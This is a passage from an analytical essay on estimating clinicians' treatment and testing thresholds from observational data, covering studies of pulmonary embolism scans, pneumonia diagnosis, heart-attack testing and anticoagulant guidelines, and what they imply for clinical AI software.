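The last column matters for putting these thresholds into software. A model that predicts embolism would need a cut-off of 2.0% or 6.7% to match the same average doctor, depending on a false-positive rate that nobody has measured well. A developer who used 5.6% would confuse the chance of a positive scan with the chance of disease.

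The finding of overtesting also depends on the value placed on a patient's life and on whether financial costs are counted. The $25,000 benefit comes from valuing an elderly patient's life at $1 million. At half that value, the best threshold rises to 14.3%. If scans and treatment cost nothing, the threshold falls to 4.3%, and most of the overtesting disappears. Many of these doctors may therefore have been making sensible decisions for their patients without considering financial costs.

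### Thresholds and risk estimates

The larger problem was that doctors scanned the wrong patients. They ordered scans at 4.7% of visits both for patients who had been in hospital in the previous 30 days and for those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. But 19.8% of the scans were positive in the first group and only 5.2% in the second. Doctors seem to have reacted to breathlessness and chest pain, which COPD also causes, and given too little weight to the patient's history. They also scanned Black patients less often than others, at 3.1% of visits compared with 3.9%, although a higher share of Black patients' scans were positive.

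Abaluck and colleagues simulated a fix for each problem. Raising every low threshold to 6.2% would halve the number of scans and save $8.1 million across the sample. Weighting the risk factors correctly, without changing any doctor's threshold, would be worth $35.9 million. With correct weights, doctors would order about 14% more scans and get 50% more positive results. When the researchers estimated the weights on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gain was somewhat smaller, but net benefit still tripled.

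This is encouraging for people who want AI to follow clinicians' own thresholds. A system could take its threshold from the doctors and its probabilities from a well-calibrated model, and most of the benefit would come from the probabilities. But that works only if the estimated threshold reflects the doctors' values, and Abaluck and colleagues say it may not. Their method can't distinguish a doctor with a low threshold from one who overestimates how many patients have embolisms. A doctor who wants to scan at a 10% risk but thinks every risk is twice its true value will scan patients whose true risk is 5%. Software with accurate probabilities and a 5% cut-off would scan many patients this doctor wouldn't scan if they knew the true risks.

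The same ambiguity affects particular groups of patients. Metastatic cancer raises the risk of embolism, but doctors scanned patients with it less than their risk justified. They may have mistakenly underestimated the risk, or they may have made a value judgement that finding a clot does less good when someone is already dying of cancer. Their scanning decisions would look the same either way. Abaluck and colleagues argue that differences in value are unlikely to explain most of their results, because doctors also underscanned the younger patients in the sample, who had more years of life to gain.

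### Two doctors with the same cut-off

Doctors with the same threshold can also test at different rates because one is better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Suppose two doctors both test anyone whose risk they estimate at 10% or more. Each sees 1,000 patients, half with a 2% risk and half with a 20% risk. The first doctor can tell the groups apart, so tests only the 500 high-risk patients and finds 100 cases. The second can't, so correctly estimates everyone's risk at the average of 11% and tests all 1,000.

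An analyst whose records distinguish the two groups sees the second doctor testing patients with a 2% risk and concludes that this doctor's cut-off is 2% or lower. A 2% cut-off means accepting 49 needless tests to find one case, but both doctors would accept only nine. Software that used the 2% cut-off and the better records would test all 1,000 patients. The extra 500 tests would find 10 cases, a trade-off the second doctor would reject if anyone explained it.

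The error can also go the other way. If three-quarters of the patients were low-risk, the average risk would be 6.5%, and the second doctor would test nobody. The same analyst would see that patients at 20% risk went untested and conclude that the doctor's cut-off was above 20%, although the change in the mix of patients had not affected the doctor's values.

Even the first doctor's threshold remains uncertain. A doctor with any cut-off between 2% and 20% would have tested the same 500 patients, so the records are consistent with accepting anywhere from 4 to 49 needless tests per case.

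### Radiologists' skill

Radiologists also vary widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2023) concluded that much of this variation came from skill. They used 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, according to their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The role of diagnostic skill*. At a given place and time, which radiologist reads an X-ray is close to random. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

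In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases on average. If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. A miss here means that a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within a few days.

Random assignment lets researchers rank some radiologists by skill without knowing how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 randomly assigned X-rays. The first diagnoses 90 patients and misses 20 cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 25. Because the assignment was random, both groups contain about the same number of cases. The second radiologist therefore caught about 5 fewer cases and raised about 35 more false alarms. That result is worse however one weighs the two errors, so the second radiologist must be less skilled.

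Less skilled radiologists have a good reason to diagnose pneumonia in more patients. If missing pneumonia is much worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it, a radiologist who has trouble telling which X-rays show pneumonia has to diagnose it in many doubtful cases to avoid missing real ones. An analyst who assumed that all radiologists were equally skilled would mistake this for a stronger fear of missing pneumonia.

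To estimate radiologists' values, Chan and colleagues had to make further assumptions about how radiologists' impressions relate to the disease and how skill and values vary together. Under those assumptions, the average radiologist considered a missed pneumonia 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Radiologists' values were fairly similar, with a ratio of 5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of about 15% and 11%. Variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% if all radiologists had the same skill, and by 29% if they all had the same ratio. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat all the variation in their decisions as disagreement about values.

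The researchers also simulated a rule that made every radiologist use the same cut-off for how suspicious an X-ray looks. Unnecessary diagnoses fell, but missed cases rose, and the overall result was worse. This is compatible with a common treatment threshold, because the same level of suspicion can imply different probabilities of disease. When a weaker radiologist finds an X-ray only mildly suspicious, the patient is more likely to have pneumonia than when a skilled one does, because the weaker radiologist's impressions are less reliable. Radiologists of different skill should therefore set different cut-offs for suspicion, even if they give the same relative weight to missed cases and unnecessary diagnoses. Software should likewise keep that relative weight and set its cut-off according to its own accuracy.

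### Separating mistakes from values

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) gives two conditions under which an analyst can call a decision a mistake, even if different values, beliefs and skills could all have produced it. The analyst must be willing to assume that some patient characteristics affect the doctor's estimate of risk but not how bad each error would be. The analyst must also be able to put limits on how many of the untested patients had the disease.

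Without the first condition, someone can always defend the doctor's decisions by saying that the doctor cares more about finding embolisms in patients with COPD than in patients who were recently in hospital. They can also say, if the second condition fails, that the doctor saw unrecorded signs and left only healthy patients untested. Rambachan proves that if either condition fails, such explanations can make almost any set of decisions look consistent with accurate beliefs.

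Random assignment can supply the limits. Suppose patients are assigned to doctors at random, and consider those who were recently in hospital. One doctor scans 20% of them and finds embolisms in 4% of the whole group. Another scans 60% and finds embolisms in 10%. Since the two groups are alike, at least 10% of the first doctor's patients also had embolisms. The first doctor found only 4%, so at least another 6% were among the 80% left unscanned, which means at least 7.5% of the unscanned patients had an embolism.

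If only 5% of the first doctor's scans of patients with COPD had been positive, and neither COPD nor a recent hospital stay affected how much an embolism matters, no threshold could explain the doctor's decisions. A threshold of 5% or less would have meant scanning more of the recently hospitalised patients, and a higher one would have meant scanning fewer of those with COPD. The doctor must therefore have ranked patients wrongly. If 9% of the COPD scans had been positive instead, any threshold from 7.5% to 9% would have been consistent with the decisions, so even under favourable conditions this method gives a range for the threshold.

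Rambachan tried the method on New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm. When the algorithm took over only the decisions where they made mistakes, the results were never worse and were up to 20% better. Replacing the judges completely could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed court dates.

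The method makes weaker assumptions than the embolism study did, since it lets doctors differ in both skill and values. But it still requires an assumption about which characteristics may affect values. Rambachan suggests following the usual practice in the field, relying on social or legal rules about what ought to matter, or trying several assumptions and reporting how the results change. The second option is attractive for clinical AI because a hospital can decide that a patient's insurance should never affect how bad a missed embolism is, and treat any such pattern in its doctors' decisions as something the software must not learn. It would be much harder to make the same rule for metastatic cancer.

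### Why uncertain cases reveal more

Inverse decision theory infers a person's values from their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, asked how many decisions this takes. In the simplest version, the analyst knows each patient's risk, and the doctor treats everyone above a fixed threshold and nobody below it. The threshold must then lie between the highest risk among untreated patients and the lowest risk among treated patients.

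An analyst can learn almost nothing about a doctor's threshold from clear cases. Suppose one doctor considers a missed pneumonia five times as bad as unnecessary treatment, and another considers it nine times as bad. Both would treat a patient with a 90% chance of pneumonia and send home a patient with a 1% chance. Only the second would treat a patient with a 12% chance, so that case distinguishes them. If every patient's diagnosis were certain, any threshold between 0 and 1 would fit the decisions, however many the analyst collected.

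How precisely an analyst can estimate the threshold therefore depends on how many patients are near it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within a distance ε (epsilon) of the true threshold, with a probability of at least 1 − δ (delta), if the number of decisions is at least:

ln(2/δ) / (share of patients within ε on each side of the threshold)

Suppose a hospital wants to know a doctor's threshold to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If 1% of patients fall in the one-point band just above the threshold and another 1% in the band just below it, the formula gives ln(40)/0.01, or about 370 decisions. With that many, the records are 95% likely to include at least one patient from each band. If only 0.1% of patients fall in each band, the hospital needs about 3,700 decisions. A busy emergency doctor might make that many about a common complaint, but probably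 not about a rare disease.

The theory can also handle some imperfect doctors. If the analyst knows what information a doctor ignores, they can recalculate each patient's risk without it. In the example with two doctors, all of the second doctor's patients would then have a risk of 11%. The analyst could conclude only that this doctor's threshold is 11% or lower, which is imprecise but correct. If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor ignores, they may still be able to recover the threshold under extra conditions, but they need many more decisions. Making the estimate ten times as precise would then take up to a hundred times as many decisions, compared with ten times as many in the simple case.

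Real doctors' decisions are less tidy than this. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know patients' true risks and that people may not minimise expected harm. They also show that an analyst who assumes only that a doctor comes close to the best possible result can't determine the threshold precisely, even with unlimited data. No cut-off cleanly separates the patients for whom the Cleveland Clinic doctors prescribed treatment from those for whom they didn't, so a single figure for their threshold describes only a tendency.

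### Removing outlying decisions

If some decisions are mistakes, a developer might try to delete them before estimating what doctors value. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, did this with a Boston hospital's intensive care records for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which extends the same idea to a series of decisions. It uses the treatments doctors gave as patients' conditions changed to infer how desirable the doctors considered each condition.

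The researchers grouped patients' vital signs and laboratory results into 200 conditions and ran the algorithm on all the records. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best treatment under the inferred values, deleted the worst-scoring half, and ran the algorithm again. They did not use patients' outcomes to decide which treatments were poor, because some doctors treat sicker patients than others.

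That is a sensible precaution, but "suboptimal" here means treatment that most colleagues would not have given. Deleting such treatment, like pooling decisions, can't remove a mistake that most doctors share. If most emergency doctors give too little weight to a recent hospital stay, a doctor who weighs it correctly will look like an outlier, and the method may delete the better decisions. It may also delete decisions based on something the vital signs didn't show.

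After the deletions, the new treatment policies scored higher for all groups of patients with low blood pressure. For sepsis, the gain was larger for Black patients than for White patients. Bovenzi and colleagues suggest that correcting poor treatment might particularly help some groups. The scores are calculated from the inferred values, so they don't show that anyone would have lived longer. The method also produces a score for each condition, which a developer can't convert directly into a ratio of the harm from missed treatment to the harm from unnecessary treatment.

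### What a developer would have to assume

Data on decisions and outcomes can show that doctors differ. With random assignment, they can also show that some doctors predict worse than others or rank their patients wrongly. The data can narrow the threshold to a range, but to infer a cost ratio, a developer has to assume something about what the doctors believed when they decided and which differences between patients they had good reason to care about.

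Hospitals could make the first assumption unnecessary by having doctors record their own estimate of the risk before ordering a test. An analyst could then compare each decision with that estimate, as *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* does with AI models' separately stated probabilities. The doctor who couldn't tell patients apart would have written 11% every time, and nobody would have inferred a 2% cut-off. Doctors might find this tedious, and some might adjust the estimate to justify a decision they had already made. But a few hundred estimates for patients near the likely threshold would be more useful than thousands for patients whose treatment was never in doubt.

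Data on doctors' beliefs can't show which differences between patients should affect the treatment threshold. If doctors use a higher threshold for patients with metastatic cancer, the hospital still has to decide whether its software should do the same.

A hospital may not need an exact threshold, though. If the radiologists' estimates are roughly right, their thresholds for pneumonia lie mostly between 11% and 15%. A patient with a 5% or 40% probability of pneumonia would get the same advice whichever threshold in that range the software used. The hospital could have the software make recommendations for patients outside the range and show the doctor only the probability for patients within it.

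## Whether clinicians who depart from guidelines are right

A hospital that has estimated its doctors' thresholds still has to decide whether its software should use them. A doctor who departs from a guideline may have noticed something the guideline leaves out, or may be wrong.

Two American research projects have examined whether clinicians who depart from guidelines are right, with differing results. A study of heart-attack testing found that doctors overlook patients they should test. A study of stroke prevention first suggested that doctors should follow guidelines more strictly, but a later version suggests that strict adherence might do worse than choosing patients at random.

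### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined how emergency doctors at a top-ranked US hospital decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The latest version, from April 2023, covers 246,265 visits between 2010 and 2015. The doctors had two main tests. A stress test monitors the heart while it works harder than usual, for example while the patient walks on a treadmill, and costs about $4,000. In catheterisation, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage, and can open one during the same procedure with a stent (a metal tube). Catheterisation costs about $28,000 and causes a stroke in roughly 1 patient in 230.

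Doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% went on to have a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict that result from 16,405 details the hospital already had when the patient arrived. They checked the model on patients they had left out of the training data.

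The table divides the tested patients in that check into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column covers all patients at each level of risk, including those whom doctors didn't test.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life saved | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
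| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

A common US limit on the cost of care is $150,000 per year of life saved, and 62% of the tests exceeded it. The average was $89,714 per year of life saved, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the hospital was testing sensibly. In their appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) calculate that the $150,000 limit is in effect a testing threshold of a 12% chance of a positive result. Someone who put a higher value on a year of life would set the threshold lower and find less overtesting.

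Some of the waste came from the choice of test. Stress tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved even in the highest-risk group, so choosing patients better would not have made them worthwhile. Catheterisation, by contrast, was good value in the three highest-risk groups.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients at the highest predicted risk. The records don't show how many of the other 62% had blocked arteries, a gap known as the selective labels problem.

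The model's predictions for untested patients are far too high to take at face value. It predicts 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk patients whom doctors left untested, compared with the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. If the predictions were right, doctors would be missing about 90% of heart attacks. Studies from before hospitals tested widely estimated that doctors missed between 2% and 11%.

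The electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, helps explain the error. Doctors order an ECG for only some patients, so the researchers left it out of the main model. When they added it for the patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for every untested patient at the highest risk. Doctors had partly used the ECG to decide whom to test, so the model had learned from patients whose ECGs looked worse than those of other people with similar records. As a result, it overestimated the risk of everyone else. Any developer who trains a model on test results and then applies it to untested patients can make the same mistake.

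Untested patients have no test results, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. An untreated blockage often leads to death, a dangerous heart rhythm or a late diagnosis of heart attack. Emergency doctors already use decision scores, such as the HEART score, that are meant to keep the rate of such events below 2% among untested patients. By the profession's own standard, doctors should have considered testing any group with a higher rate.

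The event rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, so most of them didn't need a test. But it was 8.3% in the riskiest group, which contained fewer than 1 in 100 untested patients. These rates are based on events that happened, so the finding doesn't depend on the model's inflated predictions.

Some doctors seem to have missed the danger, rather than recognised it and decided that the patient was too frail for a stent. The researchers had already excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer. They also reasoned that a doctor who suspected a heart problem in a frail patient would still order an ECG, because it is cheap and painless and helps with the choice of drugs. Yet among high-risk untested patients who never had an ECG, and whose doctors therefore seem not to have suspected a heart attack, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days.

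### High-testing and low-testing shifts

To find out whether testing such patients would help them, the researchers compared shifts. The nurses who first assess patients influence what doctors do later, and some teams are more inclined than others to raise the possibility of a heart attack. A patient's chance of being tested therefore depends partly on who is on duty. For each patient, the researchers calculated how often doctors tested the other patients on the same shift. They compared patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts, allowing for the hour, the day of the week and predicted risk. The two groups were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease.

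On average, more testing made no detectable difference to patients' health. Among high-risk patients, however, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were 32% (2.5 percentage points) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts.

The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. In their cost calculations, the researchers assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that prompt treatment prevents a quarter of the harm. On those assumptions, with 43% of tests positive, testing every high-risk patient instead of none would prevent about 2 deaths per 100 patients. The estimated effect is larger, although even the quarter of shifts with the most testing tested only about a third of these patients. Diagnosis also leads to drug treatment, which may explain part of the gap, and the estimate has a wide margin of error.

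The researchers found no benefit for patients at low risk of a blockage. They argue that if an alert triage team were also saving lives in other ways, it should have helped these patients too.

### Why moving one cut-off doesn't help

Mullainathan and Obermeyer use a simple model to explain how the same doctors can test too much and too little. Let b be the true probability of a blockage. Testing is worthwhile when:

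b > (cT + p × cS) / (q × τ − (q − p) × cS)

Here cT is the cost of the test, cS is the cost of a stent, and τ (tau) is the value of treating a blockage. The test comes out positive with probability q if there is a blockage and p if there isn't. Doctors don't know b, so they use their own estimate, h. They may also gain something from testing, such as a fee, which the model calls ν (nu). They test when:

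h > (cT − ν + p × cS) / (q × τ − (q − p) × cS)

If h is accurate, the fee lowers the cut-off and causes only overtesting, so raising the cut-off again would fix this. If h is inaccurate, doctors can test patients who don't need the test and miss others who do.

Suppose a man with chest pain has a 3% chance of a blockage, but the doctor thinks it is 15%. A woman with nausea and some worrying blood results from last year has a 20% chance, but the doctor thinks it is 6%. With a cut-off of 12%, the doctor tests the man and sends the woman home. With a cut-off of 5%, the doctor tests both, and with 16%, neither. No cut-off would make this doctor test only the woman.

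The hospital's records show the same pattern. Doctors tested 3.0% of low-risk patients and 32.3% of high-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, but 0.4% and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. Doctors who tested less cut useful and wasteful tests in about the same proportion, so paying hospitals to test less could lead to deaths.

Doctors seem to misjudge risk because they consider too few facts and give some of them too much weight. A model with 49 variables best predicted their decisions, while predicting the test results took 224 variables. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than those without it. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

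In a simulation that the researchers call very conservative, choosing patients better would cut the number of tests by 47%. Of the remaining tests, 29% would go to patients whom doctors don't currently test.

### How far the heart-attack results go

The strongest evidence comes from one hospital, but the researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States. In that sample, 52.6% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, and the number of undertested patients was at least 17.9% of the number tested. The Medicare data lacked ECGs, laboratory results and shift times, so the researchers couldn't check whether doctors had suspected a heart problem or whether extra testing saved lives.

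The amount of undertesting is also very uncertain. In the hospital data, correcting it would increase the number of tests by between 15.6% and 99.5%. The low figure includes only the highest-risk group, in which more testing reduced deaths. The high figure includes every group in which testing looked cost-effective, though doctors may have had good reasons not to test some of those patients. The shift comparison also provides no evidence about patients who would go untested even on the highest-testing shifts.

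The study also did not test what would happen if doctors followed a guideline score. These scores typically use an ECG or a blood test, which many of the overlooked patients never had. The results therefore support the guidelines' 2% standard more than they support the scores. Even that standard may be slightly too low if cost matters, because the researchers calculated that testing becomes cost-effective at an event rate of about 3%. The riskiest untested patients had event rates well above both figures.

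### Stroke prevention and the CHADS2 score

Preventing strokes in people with atrial fibrillation is a harder case, because warfarin, the drug in the Nova Scotia interviews, more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. From 2006, US guidelines based the decision on the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. They recommended that patients with two or more points generally get an anticoagulant. The score was designed to predict strokes, and the guidelines gave no explicit instructions on how to account for the risk of bleeding.

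*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examined whether nearly 5,800 doctors treated 113,000 US veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The researchers searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of CHADS2, a stroke-risk score. Before mentioning it, doctors treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, the share of low-scoring patients they treated fell by 4.9 percentage points and the share of high-scoring patients they treated rose by 1.6 points, but they still departed from the guidelines in more than 40% of cases.

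To judge those departures, the researchers used machine learning on data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin reduces each patient's risk of stroke. They then simulated treating the same number of veterans but choosing them differently. In the abstract of the July 2021 version, they conclude that stricter adherence to guidelines "could prevent 24% more strokes", but that figure is for a new rule they built with machine learning. Strict use of CHADS2 itself would have prevented 18% more.

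The estimated gains have shrunk. In the abstract of the July 2020 version, the gain from an ideal rule was 47%. By November 2022, Abaluck and colleagues had reduced that estimate to 22%, and their estimate for strict use of CHADS2 to 14%. They still concluded that doctors chose patients about as well as random selection would. Doctors had treated 49.8% of the veterans and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented.

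For all of these figures, the researchers assumed that warfarin causes the same amount of extra bleeding in every veteran. They used the average, 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 people a year, because the trials hadn't shown which patients it harms most. Doctors often say they withhold warfarin from frail patients because they fear bleeding. If the extra risk is the same for everyone, withholding warfarin from frail patients prevents no more bleeding than withholding it from others.

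### Two assumptions about bleeding

The same team dropped this assumption in slides from February 2025. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, found that the veterans with the most to gain from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding even without it. The veterans' average risk was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% for untreated patients in the trials. Nobody knows how much extra bleeding warfarin causes in high-risk patients, so the researchers considered two possibilities:

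- In scenario A, the extra bleeding is unrelated to how much a patient benefits.
- In scenario B, the extra bleeding is proportional to the patient's existing risk, so someone with twice the risk suffers twice the harm.

The choice of scenario can reverse the advice. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients who would benefit a lot from warfarin and 100 who would benefit less:

| Per 100 patients | High benefit | Low benefit |
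|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds without warfarin | 8 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds in scenario A | 2 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds in scenario B | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Treating half of each group, as random choice would on average, prevents 4.5 strokes and causes 2 extra bleeds in either scenario. A doctor who follows a stroke score treats high-benefit patients first and needs to treat only 75 of them to prevent 4.5 strokes. That causes 1.5 extra bleeds in scenario A, fewer than random choice, but 2.4 in scenario B, which is more.

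More generally, the doctor in scenario A should first treat the patients whose stroke risk would fall the most with treatment. In scenario B, the doctor should divide that fall by the patient's existing bleeding risk and start with the patients who have the largest ratio.

The trials don't settle which scenario is closer to the truth. In trials where untreated patients bled more, warfarin also tended to cause more extra bleeding, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may be no relationship. Another comparison favours scenario B. Among trial patients who took warfarin, those with a higher predicted bleeding risk bled more. But the prediction failed to identify who would bleed without warfarin, so it may not measure the right thing.

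### The worst-case criterion

Abaluck and colleagues therefore judge each rule by its result in the scenario where it does worse, and look for the rule for which that result is best. Economists call this the maxmin criterion. In the example, the worse result is 2.4 extra bleeds for the stroke score and 2 for random choice, so random choice is better by this criterion.

The researchers prove that under the best rule by this criterion, the treated patients have the same average bleeding risk as all patients, so treatment causes the same number of extra bleeds in both scenarios. Roughly, the rule selects patients who would benefit more than others with a similar bleeding risk. The criterion is cautious, and a hospital with good reason to think scenario B more likely would do better to give that scenario more weight.

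By this criterion, CHADS2 and the score that replaced it can do worse than random choice. The researchers also modelled how each doctor responds to a patient's expected benefit and bleeding risk, and simulated the results. More than 90% of doctors did better than strict use of CHADS2 in scenario B, but none did in scenario A.

In both simulations, the doctors tend to avoid treating patients with a high bleeding risk, who are also often the patients with the most to gain. This prevents many bleeds in scenario B, but in scenario A it prevents none and allows more strokes. Whether the doctors are right therefore depends on how many bleeds warfarin causes in high-risk patients, which the trials didn't establish.

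Beating CHADS2 in scenario B is also a low standard, because random choice can beat it. And doctors may be poor judges of bleeding risk. The 2022 version cites a survey in which physicians' estimates were badly wrong.

These comparisons concern which patients doctors choose to treat, and doctors could choose well but still treat too few. On the 2022 figures, treating every veteran would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 bleeds per 10,000 patients in a year. Physicians and patients in Nova Scotia both considered a stroke worse than a severe bleed, so by either group's ratio, treating everyone would do more good than treating half. The advantage would be smaller if warfarin causes more bleeding in veterans than in trial patients, but doctors who rightly worry about bleeding may still be too reluctant to treat.

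### Pooling doctors' judgements

Individual doctors' decisions about warfarin vary a great deal for no obvious reason. In the 2022 study, the main model explained less than 3% of the variation in who got the drug. In the 2025 slides, the researchers removed much of this noise by ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them, ignoring differences in how often individual doctors prescribe.

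In a seminar abstract for the same project, the researcher Chan reports that this pooled ranking does better than strict adherence to existing guidelines under the worst-case criterion. This is the best evidence so far for building clinicians' collective judgement into software, but it comes from a simulation, and the slides describe the approach as unproven. The pooled ranking also depends on doctors having noticed bleeding risk, because pooling keeps any errors that doctors share. Pooling emergency doctors' decisions about heart attacks, for example, would preserve the excessive weight they give to chest pain.

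### Evidence from newer trials

Two trials presented in August 2026 tested anticoagulants in patients for whom there had been little evidence. PHRI's *New findings call for individualized stroke prevention after brain bleed* (2026) describes ENRICH-AF, a trial in 948 people with atrial fibrillation who had survived a bleed in or around the brain. Their average age was 77, and the large trials behind the standard advice had excluded people like them. Half took edoxaban, a newer anticoagulant, and the rest took no anticoagulant. Over about 28 months, 11.8% of the edoxaban group had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 12.8% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Major bleeding affected 11.6% of the edoxaban group and 5.2% of the other group.

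A stroke score alone would favour an anticoagulant for many of these patients. The trial suggests that doctors who withheld one were usually right.

The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) summarises the other trial, which involved 1,803 South Korean patients with an average age of 60 and an intermediate risk of stroke. After two years, 0.5% of those on a newer anticoagulant had suffered a stroke, a clot elsewhere, a major bleed or death from heart disease, compared with 1.5% of those without one. Major bleeding was about equally common in both groups. According to epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026), US and European guidelines recommend only that doctors consider treating such patients. The result favours doctors who treat them, but it rests on just 13 strokes, 3 with treatment and 10 without.

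Together, the trials fit scenario B better than scenario A, because anticoagulants caused much more bleeding in the patients who were already prone to it. But the trials are still weak evidence about the veterans, since survivors of a brain bleed are an extreme group and neither trial used warfarin.

### Patients whom trials leave out

Trials often enrol too few of the people whom a drug is most likely to harm. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, measured this for cancer drugs using US cancer registry data linked to Medicare claims. Starting one of these drugs raised a patient's chance of going to hospital with a serious side effect by 2 percentage points a month. The increase was 2.5 times as large for patients at the 90th percentile of risk as for those at the 10th, but the high-risk patients were only a quarter as likely to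 join a trial.

As a result, serious harm was 15% greater among the patients the drugs were meant for than among those in the trials. That amounts to one extra hospital stay a year for every 25 patients. Regulators could reduce the gap by requiring trials to enrol more high-risk patients, but the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't formally regulate their enrolment.

In the formula for preventive drugs, the threshold rises in proportion to the risk of harm. If a panel uses a trial's harm figure and the true average is 15% higher, a 5% threshold should be 5.75%. For a patient who faces 2.5 times the harm that the panel assumed, the threshold should be 12.5%. A doctor who hesitates to treat such a patient may be correcting for the guideline's underestimate of the patient's risk of harm.

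The study is about cancer drugs, so it doesn't show that warfarin follows the same pattern. It also doesn't show that doctors can tell which of their own patients face the greatest harm.

### Copying doctors or enforcing a guideline

An AI system that copied emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for heart attacks would recommend too many tests for people with chest pain and miss high-risk patients with less typical symptoms. The hospital couldn't fix this by adjusting the system's cut-off, because the system would have learned the doctors' flawed ranking of patients by risk. The hospital would need a separate estimate of risk, checked against what later happened to untested patients.

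A system that applied the guidelines' 2% cut-off to such an estimate could find patients whom doctors overlook. But a model without ECG results overestimates many patients' risk, so the system shouldn't recommend catheterisation directly. It could suggest an ECG for anyone above the cut-off who hasn't had one, then recalculate the risk. That would cost little and target the patients whose doctors had never suspected a heart problem.

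For anticoagulants, enforcing a stroke score is riskier than copying the pooled judgement of many doctors. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* seemed to support strict enforcement, but a hospital that acted on it would have given more anticoagulants to patients with a high risk of bleeding. Copying doctors' pooled judgement would preserve their caution about bleeding, which the score does not reflect, but might also preserve their habit of leaving half of patients untreated. A hospital could instead rank patients by the pooled decisions and use an explicit cost ratio to decide how many to treat.

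*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) trained experimental AI systems on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent clots. For anyone with a history of atrial fibrillation, a fixed guideline rule blocked antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, unless the patient also got an anticoagulant. But the data lacked the repeated blood tests needed to monitor bleeding risk. The researchers did not put the systems into use and concluded that safe use would require such monitoring data.

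Before replacing a guideline with a new rule, a hospital can follow the advice in *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (2025) and compare doctors' current practice, the new rule, and strict enforcement of the existing guideline. If a drug's harms are uncertain, the hospital should repeat the comparison under each plausible assumption about which patients the drug harms. If current practice is the best option under one assumption but not under another, as with warfarin, the hospital needs better data on harm before it lets software overrule doctors.

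## The thresholds that current AI systems apply

Hospitals and patients already use AI systems whose thresholds they didn't choose. Manufacturers set some thresholds before a regulator reviews the device. Others come from training data that record what doctors did, which may differ from what patients needed. Language models have default thresholds that their developers may never have examined, though a user can try to replace a default by stating in the prompt how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

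### Cut-offs fixed before sale

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018, it was the first AI system of its kind to give a result without a doctor reading the images. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. In the trial behind the authorisation, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, its sensitivity was about 87% and its specificity about 90%. A clinic can't adjust the cut-off to suit its own patients, because that would change the performance the FDA reviewed.

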